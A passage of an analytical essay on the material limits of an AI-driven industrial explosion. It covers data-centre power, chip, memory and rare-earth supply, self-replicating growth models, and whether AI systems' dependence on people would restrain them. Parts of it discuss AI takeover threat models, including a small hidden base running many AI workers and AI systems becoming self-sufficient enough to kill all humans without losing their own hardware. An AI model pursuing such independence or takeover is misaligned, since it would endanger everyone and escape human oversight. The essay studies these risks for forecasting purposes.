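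on average, and one server could replace 30 / 0.23, or about 130 workers. Each of them would then use about 92 watts, which is close to what a person's body gets from food.

Carlsmith's plausible range spans four orders of magnitude, from about a hundredth of the central figure to a hundred times as much. The last column of the table adds the computing that robots would need if they worked without a break:

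| Computing to match one brain | Workers replaced by one server | Workers replaced by 1 GW of servers | Robots that 1 GW could run, with their computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 petaFLOP per second | 13,000 | 1.1 billion | Nearly 1 million |
| 1 petaFLOP per second | 130 | 11 million | 710,000 |
| 100 petaFLOPs per second | 1.3 | 110,000 | 24,000 |

Across this range of estimates, a single large data centre would hold a workforce somewhere between the size of a small city's and that of India's or China's. The estimates also depend on someone having written software as capable as a person, which enough computing does not guarantee. Still, AI systems already do some tasks with far less computing than a brain seems to use, so Binder regards the central figure as a loose upper bound.

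Developers can afford expensive power. The IEA puts the cost of an advanced AI data centre, including its chips, at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, so a one-gigawatt site costs $40 to $50 billion. If the equipment lasts five years, that is $8 to $10 billion a year. At full power, the site would use 8.76 TWh a year, which at $80 per megawatt-hour costs about $700 million. Doubling the price of electricity would therefore raise the total yearly cost by less than a tenth, while a year's delay in getting power would leave billions of dollars' worth of chips idle.

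### Chips and memory

The shortage in chipmaking is in factories. Silicon is one of the most common elements in the Earth's crust, and designers can copy a chip design for free. A chip factory, or fab, has to keep its air almost free of dust and its floors almost free of vibration. Each wafer, a thin disc of silicon that holds many chips, goes through hundreds of steps over roughly three months. After the building is finished, engineers still have to install and tune the machines until enough of the chips work. Lee pointed out that much of the knowledge this takes is tacit.

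The Dutch company ASML has been the only commercial supplier of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest chip patterns, and it relies on the German firm Zeiss for their mirrors. TSMC makes most of the advanced AI processors. A government that wanted its own leading fab could pay for the building, but it would have to wait its turn to buy ASML's machines, and ASML needs an export licence to sell to some customers.

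In 2026 memory was the AI hardware component in shortest supply. An AI processor needs fast access to a lot of data, so manufacturers place stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside it. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of this memory. According to the IEA, the leading AI chip systems had less than 150 gigabytes of memory in 2023 and will have over 1,000 by 2027. A gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory takes up three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, and stocks fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'. Manufacturers are building new plants, but the shortage could last until at least late 2027.

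Analysts cited by the IEA estimate that present memory production can support at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year. That sounds like a severe limit, and for the companies waiting for chips it is. But at 12 kW each, 25 GW is about 2 million servers, which at Binder's central estimate could do the work of 270 million people. Karnofsky imagined 300 million AI workers in his takeover scenario. So even in a shortage, manufacturers could be adding enough computing every year for most of that workforce, if the software existed. (At the pessimistic end of Carlsmith's range, the same servers would replace fewer than 3 million people.)

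A shortage of a cheap material can also stop a fab. Chip makers use helium to cool their equipment and prevent contamination, and they have no substitute for it when making advanced chips. Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium before the 2026 conflict damaged its plants. South Korea and Taiwan, which make most advanced chips, had bought more than half of their helium from the Gulf. They have kept producing chips by using stockpiles and other contracts.

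### Machines that build chip plants

If AI systems and robots could build chip factories, those factories would make chips to run more AI systems, which could direct more robots to build more factories. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares this feedback loop with two others that need less physical work.

| What AI systems improve | Main delay | Chance that progress speeds up | Possible gain before physical limits |
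|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 10^12 times |
| Chip technology | Many months to change production and make the new chips | 65% | 10^6 times |
| Number of chips | Years to build new plants | 80% | 10^5 times, using energy captured on Earth |

Progress speeds up if doubling the effort more than doubles the result. Forethought thinks this is most likely for chip production because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, and any improvement in the robots adds to that. Raw materials could become harder to extract, but new methods have more than made up for this in the past. The percentages are rough and leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles.

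The 80 percent applies only after machines can do every job involved, from mining ore to assembling lithography equipment. Forethought expects this to happen last, because it depends on robots that nobody has built yet.

The speed of growth then depends heavily on construction time. If the number of fabs doubles with every round of building and a round takes two years, as it does now, a 100,000-fold increase takes about 33 years. With six-month rounds, it would take about eight. An AI system might shorten a round by planning the work better and building day and night. But the early rounds would probably be the slowest, because the few firms that supply the machines would have to build many more factories of their own before anyone could equip so many fabs. Progress in software would probably have changed AI systems a great deal by then, so this feedback is a poor guide to how soon they become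 dangerous. It matters more for how large they could eventually grow.

### Magnets, copper and quartz

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, and most of them are fairly common. Robots need them because magnets made with neodymium, one of the group, let small motors produce a lot of force. Mines produced about 390,000 tonnes of rare earths in 2024, and known reserves exceed 90 million tonnes, enough for more than 200 years at that rate.

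The scarce rare earth is dysprosium, which keeps a magnet strong when the motor gets hot. It makes up 2 to 4 percent of such magnets and comes mostly from clays in southern China and Myanmar. Since rare earths occur together, Binder estimates that miners have to process 50 to 100 tonnes of them for each additional tonne of dysprosium. Suppose a humanoid contains 3 kilograms of magnets, 3 percent of which is dysprosium. Ten million humanoids would need 900 tonnes of dysprosium, which would require mining 45,000 to 90,000 tonnes of rare earths, or 12 to 23 percent of the total mined in 2024. That is a large increase for one product, but the world has enough ore.

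Access is a bigger worry. China produces about 69 percent of rare earths and has 85 percent of processing capacity, according to Ekonomim's *Çin'den nadir toprak elementlerinin ihracatına ilişkin yeni karar* (2025). For gallium, which manufacturers use in power electronics and some chips, Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* (2025) gives China's share of supply in 2024 as 99 percent. China has used this position in its trade dispute with the United States, and in late 2026 some of its controls applied while it had suspended others:

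| Measure | What it covers | Present state |
|---|---|---|
| Ban of December 2024 | Gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard materials going to the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027, but exporters need licences and cannot sell to the US military |
| Licences introduced in April 2025 | Seven rare earths, including dysprosium, and magnets made from them | Remained in force when China suspended its later rules |
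| Rules of October 2025 | More materials and technology, and foreign goods with over 0.1% Chinese rare-earth content | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* (2025) lists the metals that still need export licences and reports that Chinese rare-earth exports fell for three months in a row under the controls, then rose 75 percent from September to October 2025. In November 2026, China extended its suspensions of the October rare-earth rules and the gallium export ban by only two months each. The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) covers the October rules. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) covers the gallium ban, and in it the analyst Bonnie Glaser notes that China has kept its system of export controls.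 A company planning a robot factory therefore can't count on its supply of magnets more than a few weeks ahead, unless it builds in China or keeps a large stock.

Motors can be built without rare earths. They can use ferrite magnets, which are cheap, plentiful and made mostly from iron oxide, but these store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy as rare-earth magnets of the same size, so the motors are heavier. The extra weight makes little difference in a conveyor belt, but in a robot's wrist every joint further up the arm has to lift it, so the shoulder needs a bigger motor too.

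The world has enough copper in reserves to double its stock of equipment, but mining it at the current rate would take about 35 years. People have mined about 800 million tonnes in all of history, and nearly all of it is still in use in buildings, cables and machines, so the doubling would take roughly another 800 million tonnes. Reserves are 980 million tonnes, but mines produce only about 23 million tonnes a year. Doubling the stock faster would first require building many more mines. Ore has also fallen from about 2 percent copper in 1900 to about 0.5 percent now. Binder estimates that the doubling would bring new ore down to about 0.37 percent, which means digging and crushing a third more rock per tonne of metal. Below about 0.1 percent, the copper no longer forms separate grains, and extracting it might take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

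Aluminium could replace copper in most electrical equipment long before that. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-section to carry the same current but weighs half as much, and motors wound with aluminium are about 1.3 times larger. Smelting a tonne of aluminium takes about 15 megawatt-hours. If aluminium replaced all 23 million tonnes of copper that mines produce in a year, smelters would need about 170 TWh a year, or a third of what data centres used in 2025. Substitution would therefore relieve a shortage of copper ore but require more power stations. Builders can supply these, but they would face the same wait for transformers as other buyers.

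High-purity quartz is a smaller market with fewer sellers. Manufacturers grow silicon crystals for chips from molten silicon held in crucibles made of extremely pure quartz. Quartz is common, but two companies mine most of the sufficiently pure supply, both near Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Hurricane Helene shut both operations in September 2024. They restarted within weeks, and stocks covered the gap. A longer closure would have forced crucible makers to switch to synthetic quartz, which costs more, and its production would have had to expand first.

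### A barrier or a price

Shortages of memory and power equipment have continued over the past two years even though technology companies have offered enormous sums for both, which supports the view that resources are a hard barrier. The IEA says bottlenecks have made the fastest scenarios for data-centre growth before 2030 less likely, although it sees more room for growth afterwards. Binder disagrees about raw materials. He thinks the equipment needed to mine a tonne of copper or nickel would rise two- to threefold at most over the first several doublings of the economy, which would slow an automated industry only slightly. He is more worried about oil, because building enough equipment for a fourfold increase in the economy would use up most of the remaining oil.

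These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the IEA is describing the next few years and Binder a longer period in which producers can open mines and factories. A turbine shortage limits how much anyone can build over five years, but over twenty it mostly leads buyers to pay more for turbines or use something else. Political control does not ease with time in the same way, because a government can withhold an export licence for as long as it likes, and buyers then have to develop their own supply.

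Shortages constrain large projects more than small ones. A rich company can outbid others for a transformer, so a shortage mostly raises the price it pays. Higher bids can't supply an entire industry with transformers that haven't been made. Davidson and Hadshar's industrial explosion would face every shortage at once, whereas the small base in Karnofsky's scenario would be one more customer. Ten megawatts would run about 830 servers, enough to replace more than 100,000 workers at Binder's central estimate. Resource shortages would hardly slow a project of that size, though it would still have to find someone willing to sell it the chips.

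Records of prices and output would show how quickly a barrier turns into a cost. Economists use the elasticity of supply, which for large changes is

ε = ln(Q₂/Q₁) / ln(P₂/P₁)

where Q is the quantity produced and P is the price, before and after. Memory prices have risen about tenfold. If they stayed there and output doubled by the end of 2028, ε would be 0.3, and if output rose fivefold it would be 0.7. A value that remained near zero after five years of high prices would be strong evidence of a hard barrier. Turbine and transformer makers could publish the same figures along with their delivery times, which should shorten as new factories open.

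A robot maker could compare magnets by building the same arm with neodymium and with ferrite, and reporting how much each version lifts, how fast it moves and how long its battery lasts. If China lets its suspensions of export controls lapse in January 2027, the time motor factories elsewhere take to return to normal output will show how long one government could hold up robot production.

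## How fast a fully automated industry could grow

If robots and AI systems could do every job in mining, manufacturing, energy and construction, the size of the workforce would no longer limit output, because factories could make more workers. Growth would then depend on how quickly the machines could double their own number. The most recent doubling in the world's number of robots took six years, according to Forethought, but people did much of the work of making them. Estimates of the doubling time for a fully automated industry tend to be about a year. The arithmetic behind that figure is sound, but it depends on several conditions that may not hold.

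### From one sector to four hundred

Suppose an economy makes a single good, which serves as both material and machine. Each dollar of yearly output uses up 40 cents of materials and 10 cents of replacements for worn-out machines, and producing it takes 80 cents' worth of machines. If nobody consumes anything, the remaining 50 cents goes into new machines, and the growth rate is

g = (1 − 0.40 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.625 a year

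The economy then doubles in ln 2 / 0.625, or about 1.1 years. Wages do not appear in the formula because the workers are machines too.

Nothing like this happens today, even though the machines are much the same. Binder (2026) explains in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that new factories are of little use without people to staff them. People therefore consume about four fifths of US output, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital.

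In a real economy, steelworks need electricity, power stations need steel, and both need trucks. Let x be a list of every sector's yearly output. Three tables of numbers describe what each sector needs per dollar of output: A for materials, D for replacements and B for the stock of buildings and machines. If every sector grows at the same rate g and all output is reinvested, then

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

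The left side is what the economy makes, and the right side is where it goes. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest steady growth that such an economy can sustain, now known as the von Neumann growth rate. It comes with a particular mix of sectors, because an economy with too many shops and too few foundries cannot grow that fast. (In matrix terms, 1/g is the largest eigenvalue of (I − A − D)⁻¹B, where I is the identity matrix, and x is the matching eigenvector.)

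A small example shows what a slow sector does to the total. Say machine makers need 50 cents of machines per dollar of yearly output, power stations need $4, and making a dollar's worth of machines takes 20 cents of electricity. Ignoring wear, each dollar of machine output then ties up

0.50 + 0.20 × 4 = 1.30 dollars of machines

so g is 1/1.30, or 0.77 a year. A power station takes four years to generate electricity worth its own cost, yet the whole economy doubles in 11 months, because it needs only a little electricity for each machine. If power stations cost twice as much, g would fall to 0.48. A slow sector therefore drags on growth according to how much of the economy's capital it ties up.

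### Binder's figures for the United States

Binder filled in the three tables with 2017 US government data covering 398 sectors. In 1945 the economist Wassily Leontief used similar tables to project how much steel the US would need in 1950, and Binder writes that the projection was within a couple of percentage points.

In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder keeps 2017 production methods but replaces the workers with $30,000 robots and rented computing. He then adds other costs one at a time. The figures below are from his May 2026 revision, which made the robot and computing costs more realistic and lowered the growth rates somewhat. Emergency use means every plant runs around the clock, as in a wartime mobilisation, with realistic stops for maintenance. The last two columns assume that no machine ever stops, which is a theoretical limit.

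| Costs included so far | Growth a year, emergency use | Doubling time | Growth a year, no stops | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months | 1.38 | 6 months |
| Robots and computing | 0.79 | 11 months | 1.26 | 7 months |
| Dearer mining and fuel | 0.70 | 1 year | 1.20 | 7 months |
| Construction lags | 0.59 | 1.2 years | 0.95 | 9 months |
| Consumption | 0.32 | 2.2 years | 0.57 | 1.2 years |

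Growth depends surprisingly little on the cost of robots and computers. If both cost ten times as much, the growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.46 per year, and the economy still doubles in a year and a half. At the fastest steady growth, robot factories account for 1.4 percent of output and data centres for 0.5 percent. Construction accounts for about a fifth, and machinery for 17 percent, up from 1.1 percent in today's economy.

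The last row depends on how much people choose to consume. Binder uses a standard formula from economics:

growth with consumption = (g − r) / η

r is the rate at which people discount the future, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value to them as they get richer. With r at 0.10 and η at 1.5, a g of 0.59 gives 0.33, close to the figure in the table. Binder also cites a survey in which economists most often chose 1 for η, which would give 0.49. Real owners might save more than the formula gives, because they compete. If two equal countries could each grow at 0.8 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would produce about twice as much after two years.

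The row for mining and fuel looks too optimistic. Binder doubles the equipment needed to extract minerals, oil and gas, and says this also covers the switch to a renewable grid, which needs more capital. But when he models the switch directly, at projected 2030 costs, growth falls much further. It is 0.45 a year with solar panels and four hours of batteries and 0.50 with nuclear power, compared with 0.79 for the present mix of fuels. These runs leave out construction lags and consumption. If lags reduced growth by the same proportion in the solar run as in the main one, 0.45 would become 0.38 and the economy would double in 1.8 years. Four hours of storage would also not last a winter night, and Binder leaves out extra transmission lines and backup.

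The headline doubling time of 1.2 years therefore seems to apply to an economy that keeps burning fossil fuels. Binder's August article puts the doubling time of an electrified economy closer to two years than one, which is a better estimate for growth beyond the first doubling or two.

Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries, using less detailed tables and current working hours. Excluding the United Kingdom and Ireland, whose data he considers unreliable, growth rates ranged from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France, or doubling times of 1.0 to 1.8 years. The American result is therefore not an outlier. He also says that AI helped heavily with the appendices, which explain how he built the tables, and that they are less polished than the main text, so an independent replication would be useful.

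### Construction time and faster methods

Buildings and machines produce nothing while they are under construction, and this matters more the faster the economy grows. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* explains why with a one-sector model. If capital would grow at rate a without delay, and new capital takes τ years to come into use, then

g = a × e^(−gτ)

With a delay of half a year, growth is about 0.6 when a is 0.8, 1.1 when a is 2, and only 2.7 when a is 10. Making machines more than 12 times as productive therefore raises growth only about four and a half times, because most of the gain is lost while the machines can't be used until buildings are ready.

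At the speeds in the table, however, industry could still grow quickly even if construction were slow. Materials arrive throughout a project, so on average they wait about half the construction time for it to be finished. Binder's main run assumes an average wait of six months for structures. If the wait were two years, which means about four years of building, the rate would drop from 0.79 to 0.48. He counts the time it takes to build a turbine or transformer but not the time a customer spends in the queue, on the grounds that a backlog reflects how many orders came first. That is reasonable once turbine makers are growing along with everyone else, but less so for the early years, because the queue for gas turbines alone is now about five years long.

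Binder also asks how much faster the economy could grow with methods that already exist or once did. A mine without human staff doesn't need offices, payroll systems or driver's cabs. Machines could be cheaper and wear out sooner, because when the economy doubles every year, a lathe soon becomes a tiny part of it, and building one to last 30 years is a poor investment. Old methods could also become attractive again. If robots did the work in both, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and little equipment could beat a 2017 mill with five workers and far more equipment. By Binder's measure, the growth that US methods could support has more than halved since 1947 because companies replaced workers with machines.

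Combining these changes, he estimates a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months. He is most confident about dropping everything that exists only for human staff, which by itself gives a rate of 0.88 a year with fast construction. The other gains rest on rough guesses about how much companies could cheapen each type of equipment, and he has not recalculated the cost of scarcer resources for the new methods. The faster figures are therefore plausible but deserve less weight than those in the table.

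### The first doubling

None of these rates would apply on the first day, because today's economy makes the wrong things. It has plenty of restaurants and hospitals but few foundries and hardly any robot factories. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the change, beginning with a simple case in which investors put a share f of today's output each year into a fully automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. If v is the capital needed per dollar of yearly output, total output doubles after

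T = ln(1 + gv/f) / g years

Binder finds that T is about five years if f is 13 percent, roughly what the United States already invests in physical capital, and about twelve years if f is only 0.1 percent. Because T depends on the logarithm of f, cutting investment by a factor of more than 100 delays the doubling by only about seven years. A fairly small group of enthusiasts could therefore start the process, as long as outsiders kept selling them what they could not yet make.

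Binder's fuller model covers 71 sectors and holds consumption at today's level. Machinery and metal production double within months because they start from a small base. Energy grows the slowest of the important sectors because it is already large and power stations need a lot of capital. Binder therefore uses utilities' output as his measure of overall size. The times below account for the cost of robots and computing but not for construction lags.

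| Utilities' output, compared with today | Current working hours | Emergency use |
|---|---|---|
| Twice | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| Four times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| Eight times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

With emergency use, an average construction lag of half a year and half of all output reinvested, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. With a one-year lag and 30 percent reinvested, the first doubling takes 6.7 years. Reinvesting more than about 70 percent does not help, because the sectors that make machines cannot expand any faster. Converting existing buildings saves a few months at most, because people are using most of them and much of the rest is housing.

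The number of robots grows faster than the energy supply. Under emergency use, there are more than 20 million robots in about year four and hundreds of millions by year eight. This is broadly consistent with Denain and Rivière's estimate that factories could make 5 to 10 million humanoids a year within three years of a surge in demand.

Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers in the early years, which would raise the prices of physical goods. More people might also work in factories while the boom lasted.

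Binder counts from the point when machines can already do every job, and he assumes that investors act immediately. Each year that robots spend learning to install cables or repair pumps adds to his four or five years. But companies would probably have built many robots and power stations before the last job was automated, which would shorten the wait afterwards.

### Davidson and Hadshar's two estimates

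Davidson and Hadshar reached a similar figure a year earlier with much less data. In an appendix to their note for Forethought, they use two methods to tentatively estimate that the first doubling of self-replicating robots would take "on the order of a year, rather than a month or a decade", assuming present physical technology and abundant AI labour.

The first compares the value of what manufacturers produce with the value of the capital they use. In the United States, both run to trillions of dollars. With round figures of $3 trillion in value added a year and $4 trillion in plant and equipment, manufacturing would take

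4 / 3 ≈ 1.3 years

to produce goods worth as much as its own capital. This treats frozen pizza and machine tools as equally useful for building factories, and it leaves out the mines, roads and power stations that manufacturers rely on. Running plants at night would shorten the time. The result is a fair guess at the order of magnitude and no more than that.

The other method uses a robot's payback time, which is its cost divided by its yearly earnings after expenses. A $60,000 robot that earns $60,000 a year after expenses pays for itself in one year. If its owner continuously reinvested the earnings in new robots, the number of robots would double in ln 2 times the payback time, which in this case is a little over eight months.

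But payback time is a much better guide to how eagerly investors would buy robots than to how fast an entire industry could copy itself. Binder's $30,000 robot does $30 worth of work an hour, or about $260,000 a year, so it pays for itself in six weeks. Yet the economy in his model takes about eleven months to double, even before counting construction delays. The robot needs a factory, materials and electricity to work, and these require capital too. Its earnings would also fall as robots became common and competed for the same jobs.

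The agreement between the estimates is weaker support than it looks, because Binder's calculation and the comparison of output with capital both start from the fact that, in present industry, a year's output is worth roughly as much as the equipment that made it. If that ratio is misleading, it would distort both estimates.

### Learning curves, flies and rats

With unchanging technology, the growth rate would stay the same. Davidson and Hadshar expect it to rise, partly because manufacturers get better at making things as they make more of them. Economists call this a learning curve, and the 20 percent rule for solar panels is an example. If robots and the factories that make them needed 20 percent less capital after every doubling, each doubling would take 20 percent less time than the one before. Starting from one year, the total is

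1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 years

for an infinite number of doublings. Since that is impossible, something has to break the pattern, and the useful question is when. The doubling time would fall below a week after 18 doublings, just under five years in. By then 10 million robots would have become 2.6 trillion. At 1 kilowatt each, they would use about 700 times as much electricity as the world generated in 2025.

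The learning curve could also flatten much earlier. Solar manufacturers improved while buying glass, steel and electricity from an economy growing at an ordinary pace, and their engineers had years between doublings to learn from mistakes. If doublings took a few months, many factories would be under construction before anyone knew how the previous ones had performed. Capable AI systems could analyse the results faster, but they would still have to wait to see how long parts last.

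Davidson and Hadshar look at animals to judge where growth might level off. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days when they have enough food, and rats take several weeks. Both are complicated machines that move, sense and repair themselves, so physics allows such machines to copy themselves far faster than once a year. Forethought's note suggests, based on this comparison and on learning curves, that robots might eventually replicate in days or weeks.

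Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) accepts that flies and rats prove physical things can double very fast, but calls the comparison weak evidence on its own, because people can always argue for a different one. Flies and rats also eat food that plants or other animals have already made, so they resemble a workshop supplied with finished parts. An organism that starts from raw materials would be a fairer comparison. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Forethought's note suggests duckweed, a small floating plant that can double in a day or two using sunlight, as evidence that solar panels need not take a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them. Duckweed is still an imperfect comparison, because it does not have to smelt steel or etch chips.

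Engineering estimates are more informative than comparisons with animals, but there are very few. Epoch AI could think of only one public example that makes explicit assumptions about AI, Binder's later design for a minimal solar power system. He estimated that an economy with abundant robot labour could double such a system within weeks. Energy would then no longer be the slowest sector to grow, but robots and chips have much longer supply chains, and nobody has done the same calculation for them.

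Smaller machines might also speed up growth. A commenter on the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimated how fast a machine shop that builds copies of itself could double. A full-sized shop would take about a year, but one with everything a fifth of the size would take about five weeks, because most processes run faster over shorter distances. He acknowledges that ovens and electric motors do not scale this way. A miniature industry would also have to build full-sized machines eventually to be of much use.

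### Chips and prices

Chip plants are the most obvious example of a sector that might not keep up. Binder, writing on LessWrong as djbinder, replied that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, and that companies can compensate for long construction times by building more plants at once. To double its number of plants every year when each takes two years to build, a company has to start enough construction now to have four times as many plants in two years.

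That reply works if the suppliers can build enough equipment. The US tables cannot show whether they can, because they average ASML's customers with makers of much simpler electronics, and they record the price of a lithography machine but not how few people know how to assemble one. Binder admitted that he had not looked into chips in detail and might have missed a bottleneck within a larger sector. Automated factories could partly avoid the problem by using older chips, which are easier to make and would be good enough for motors and sensors. Running the AI systems themselves on older chips would be harder.

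The same weakness affects the whole calculation, because the tables record dollars and the formula needs tonnes, kilowatt-hours and machines. Binder argues that 398 sectors are detailed enough for dollars to follow physical quantities closely. This is probably true for steel and electricity but more doubtful for machinery, which would have to grow to 16 times its present share of output. That sector includes products as different as bakery ovens and machine tools. Growth would need far more machine tools and hardly any ovens, so the average machinery factory may be a poor guide to what expanding machine-tool production would take.

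Prices can also make the calculated growth too slow, because some include large profits, which leads the tables to overstate the physical resources behind those goods. Using fewer, broader sectors also lowers the result, from 0.79 with 398 sectors to 0.71 with 71, which suggests that still finer tables might raise it. But even finer tables would not show whether a sector has hundreds of capable suppliers or only one or two, because they measure output in dollars.

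### One task in twenty

All the figures so far assume that machines do all the work, but Lee expected people to keep the last few percent of many jobs. Binder answers that workers freed from other tasks could do the remaining ones. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. That would take 4.3 doublings, or about five years at 1.2 years each, and Binder thinks engineers would probably have automated the last tasks by then.

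The reply holds only if people are able and willing to change jobs. If only a quarter of the workforce could learn the remaining tasks, production could grow only fivefold. Those tasks might well take years to learn, as tuning the equipment in a chip plant does. Fivefold growth would still be extraordinary, but growth would stop there, after little more than two doublings, unless the machines improved.

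Economists have studied the same problem as "weak links". Jones and Tonetti find that productivity has historically grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster in tasks done by machines than in tasks done by people. Automation helps mainly by moving tasks from the slow group to the fast one. In their model, fitted to this history, automation makes growth accelerate, but "remarkably" slowly, because output depends on the tasks that people still do.

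This seems to contradict Binder, but they differ over how quickly machines take over tasks, not over the arithmetic of the final cap. Jones and Tonetti expect a gradual takeover, as in the past, whereas Binder assumes that AGI makes it happen more or less at once. Once machines do everything else, output can grow enormously even if people still have to do a few tasks. Binder's 20-fold figure assumes that machines cannot make up at all for a shortage of the human task. The formula for combining inputs in the first section allows some substitution even when ρ is −1, a value at which tasks are still weak links. If everyone works on the one task in 20 that still needs people, and machines do unlimited amounts of the rest, that formula caps output at 400 times its present level.

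Trammell and Korinek, two economists who compared many models of growth, come closer to Binder on the effects of full automation. They conclude that fully automating production, so that machines can replicate themselves, would dramatically raise the growth rate, but that automating research alone might not. Many forecasts of slow growth under AI assume that people keep doing a large share of the work, so they do not contradict Binder's result.

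### Permission and demand

Governments could ban an automated industry or slow it with permit requirements. Binder thinks a lasting ban is unlikely because the profits would be so large and the factories could go almost anywhere. If one country refused, another would accept the factories and soon be much richer. His argument is strong over several decades but weaker over the first few years, when a new industry would still need lithography machines, precision gears and magnets from a handful of countries. A few governments acting together could delay everyone else for a while. They would also have time to see the growth coming, since total output takes several years to double.

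Binder's growth runs don't help much in judging how ordinary regulation would affect growth. His fastest-construction run assumes that AGI removes regulatory delays entirely, which a more intelligent machine could not do by itself. A three-year wait for planning permission at every new site might hardly slow growth, because companies could apply early. But if regulators approved only a fixed number of sites a year, growth would soon stop being exponential, much as it does when a factory gets a fixed supply of parts that it cannot make.

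People could easily want everything that the early doublings of output produced, despite the objection that nobody would want so many goods. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or over three doublings, even before counting new products.

Ordinary consumers may not be able to pay for everything a fully automated industry could produce. Trammell and Korinek find that wages could rise or fall, because workers would receive a shrinking share of a rapidly growing total income. If wages fell and the owners of the machines kept most of the income, demand would depend on what those owners and their governments wanted. Rivals in business or war might keep building factories to stay ahead of each other, and growth could then continue long after ordinary consumers could no longer afford much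 of the output.

### Possible and likely

Vasco Grilo shared Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum and commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little information about how likely it is. He is right, because Binder's von Neumann growth rates assume full automation. More detailed tables could not show whether robots will learn to repair a pump or whether a government will let them. Binder partly accepts this. He writes that predicting slow growth amounts to predicting that full automation will not happen, and that this prediction may be correct.

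The conditions are not equally important. Any one of slow construction, expensive robots, a solar grid or high consumption would lengthen the doubling time from 11 months to about a year and a half, but all four together could prevent an explosion. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, solar panels supplied the power and structures took two years to build, a rough combination of Binder's results gives growth of 0.15 to 0.2 a year. Applying the consumption formula lowers this to between 3 and 7 percent, which fast-growing countries have already achieved. If a few tasks could be done only by people, output would level off at several times today's level or more. Without such a combination of conditions, the industrial explosion fails only if robots remain unable to do a large part of hands-on work, if one essential sector cannot expand at any price, or if the people who control the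 land, the chips and the permits keep refusing to allow it. Those obstacles are much harder to quantify than the growth rate, but they are a stronger reason to doubt the explosion than any single factor in Binder's tables.

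## Whether needing people restrains AI systems

Until machines can do every job in mining, manufacturing and energy, AI systems will depend on people to keep their hardware running. An AI system that killed those people would soon lose its electricity, and later its supply of chips. How much this dependence protects people depends on how many of them AI systems need and whether those people could refuse to help.

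### What self-sufficient AI would have to do

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) describes the point at which this dependence would end. AI systems are self-sufficient if they, together with their chips, power stations, factories and robots, could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. Cotra prefers this milestone to AGI because some people already use "AGI" for existing systems. It also bears directly on the worst kind of AI takeover, since AI systems that killed everyone before reaching it would be killing themselves too.

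Such systems would first have to stay switched on, which would require robots to repair, and eventually replace, the power equipment, chips and buildings. Cotra writes that the systems might start growing by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Once those gains ran out, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build more data centres and power stations. Later they would have to find substitutes for scarce materials, cope with heat and pollution from their own industry, and prepare for rare events such as geomagnetic storms.

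The milestone also depends on what companies have built. AI is not self-sufficient while people still run every power station, even if it could run them with robots that nobody has made. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which people do odd jobs throughout the industry and nobody is sure how hard those people would be to replace.

*The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) lists 21 technologies that a self-sustaining AI system would need, from self-repair to the supply of spare parts, and concludes that complete self-sufficiency could take more than a century without human help. That estimate is less useful than the list because it relies on difficulty ratings that Yamakawa got by asking language models.

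### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years of January 2026, and more likely than not will exist within ten. In their debate, Lee gave it less than a 10 percent chance of arriving within 20 years and a 10 to 20 percent chance of never arriving. His median was 50 years, which implies at least a 40 percent chance that it arrives between 20 and 50 years after the debate, so he also takes the possibility seriously.

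Cotra and Lee disagree much less about AI systems' thinking. Cotra recalled Lee saying he would not be surprised if AI systems had the necessary mental abilities within ten years. She told 80,000 Hours that AI systems will probably beat every human expert at remote work in the early 2030s, and that they could then use human labour to build robots and take over the whole chain of chip production, perhaps within a year or two. Lee thinks the robots would not be ready, because today's lack good hands and wear out too quickly.

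Lee's point about repair depends on how many robots AI systems need. He accepts that if a thousand were enough, the AI systems could keep fixing or replacing robots that broke every week. For a large industry, the test is whether a robot works more hours between breakdowns than other robots spend repairing it and making the parts. A robot that works 140 hours and then needs ten hours of repair passes easily, but one that works 20 hours and needs 30 hours of repair takes more robot labor than it supplies, however many a factory makes.

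Some of Cotra's probability comes from the small, partly biological machines that she thinks could come before ordinary robots, so slow progress in robotics would count against only part of her forecast. Lee suspects these machines would take decades.

Lee also said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would change his mind. Shipments roughly tripled in 2026, which should move him somewhat towards Cotra's view. But he put particular weight on cost and ease of repair, and most humanoids are too new to show how well they last.

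### A chip industry without its staff

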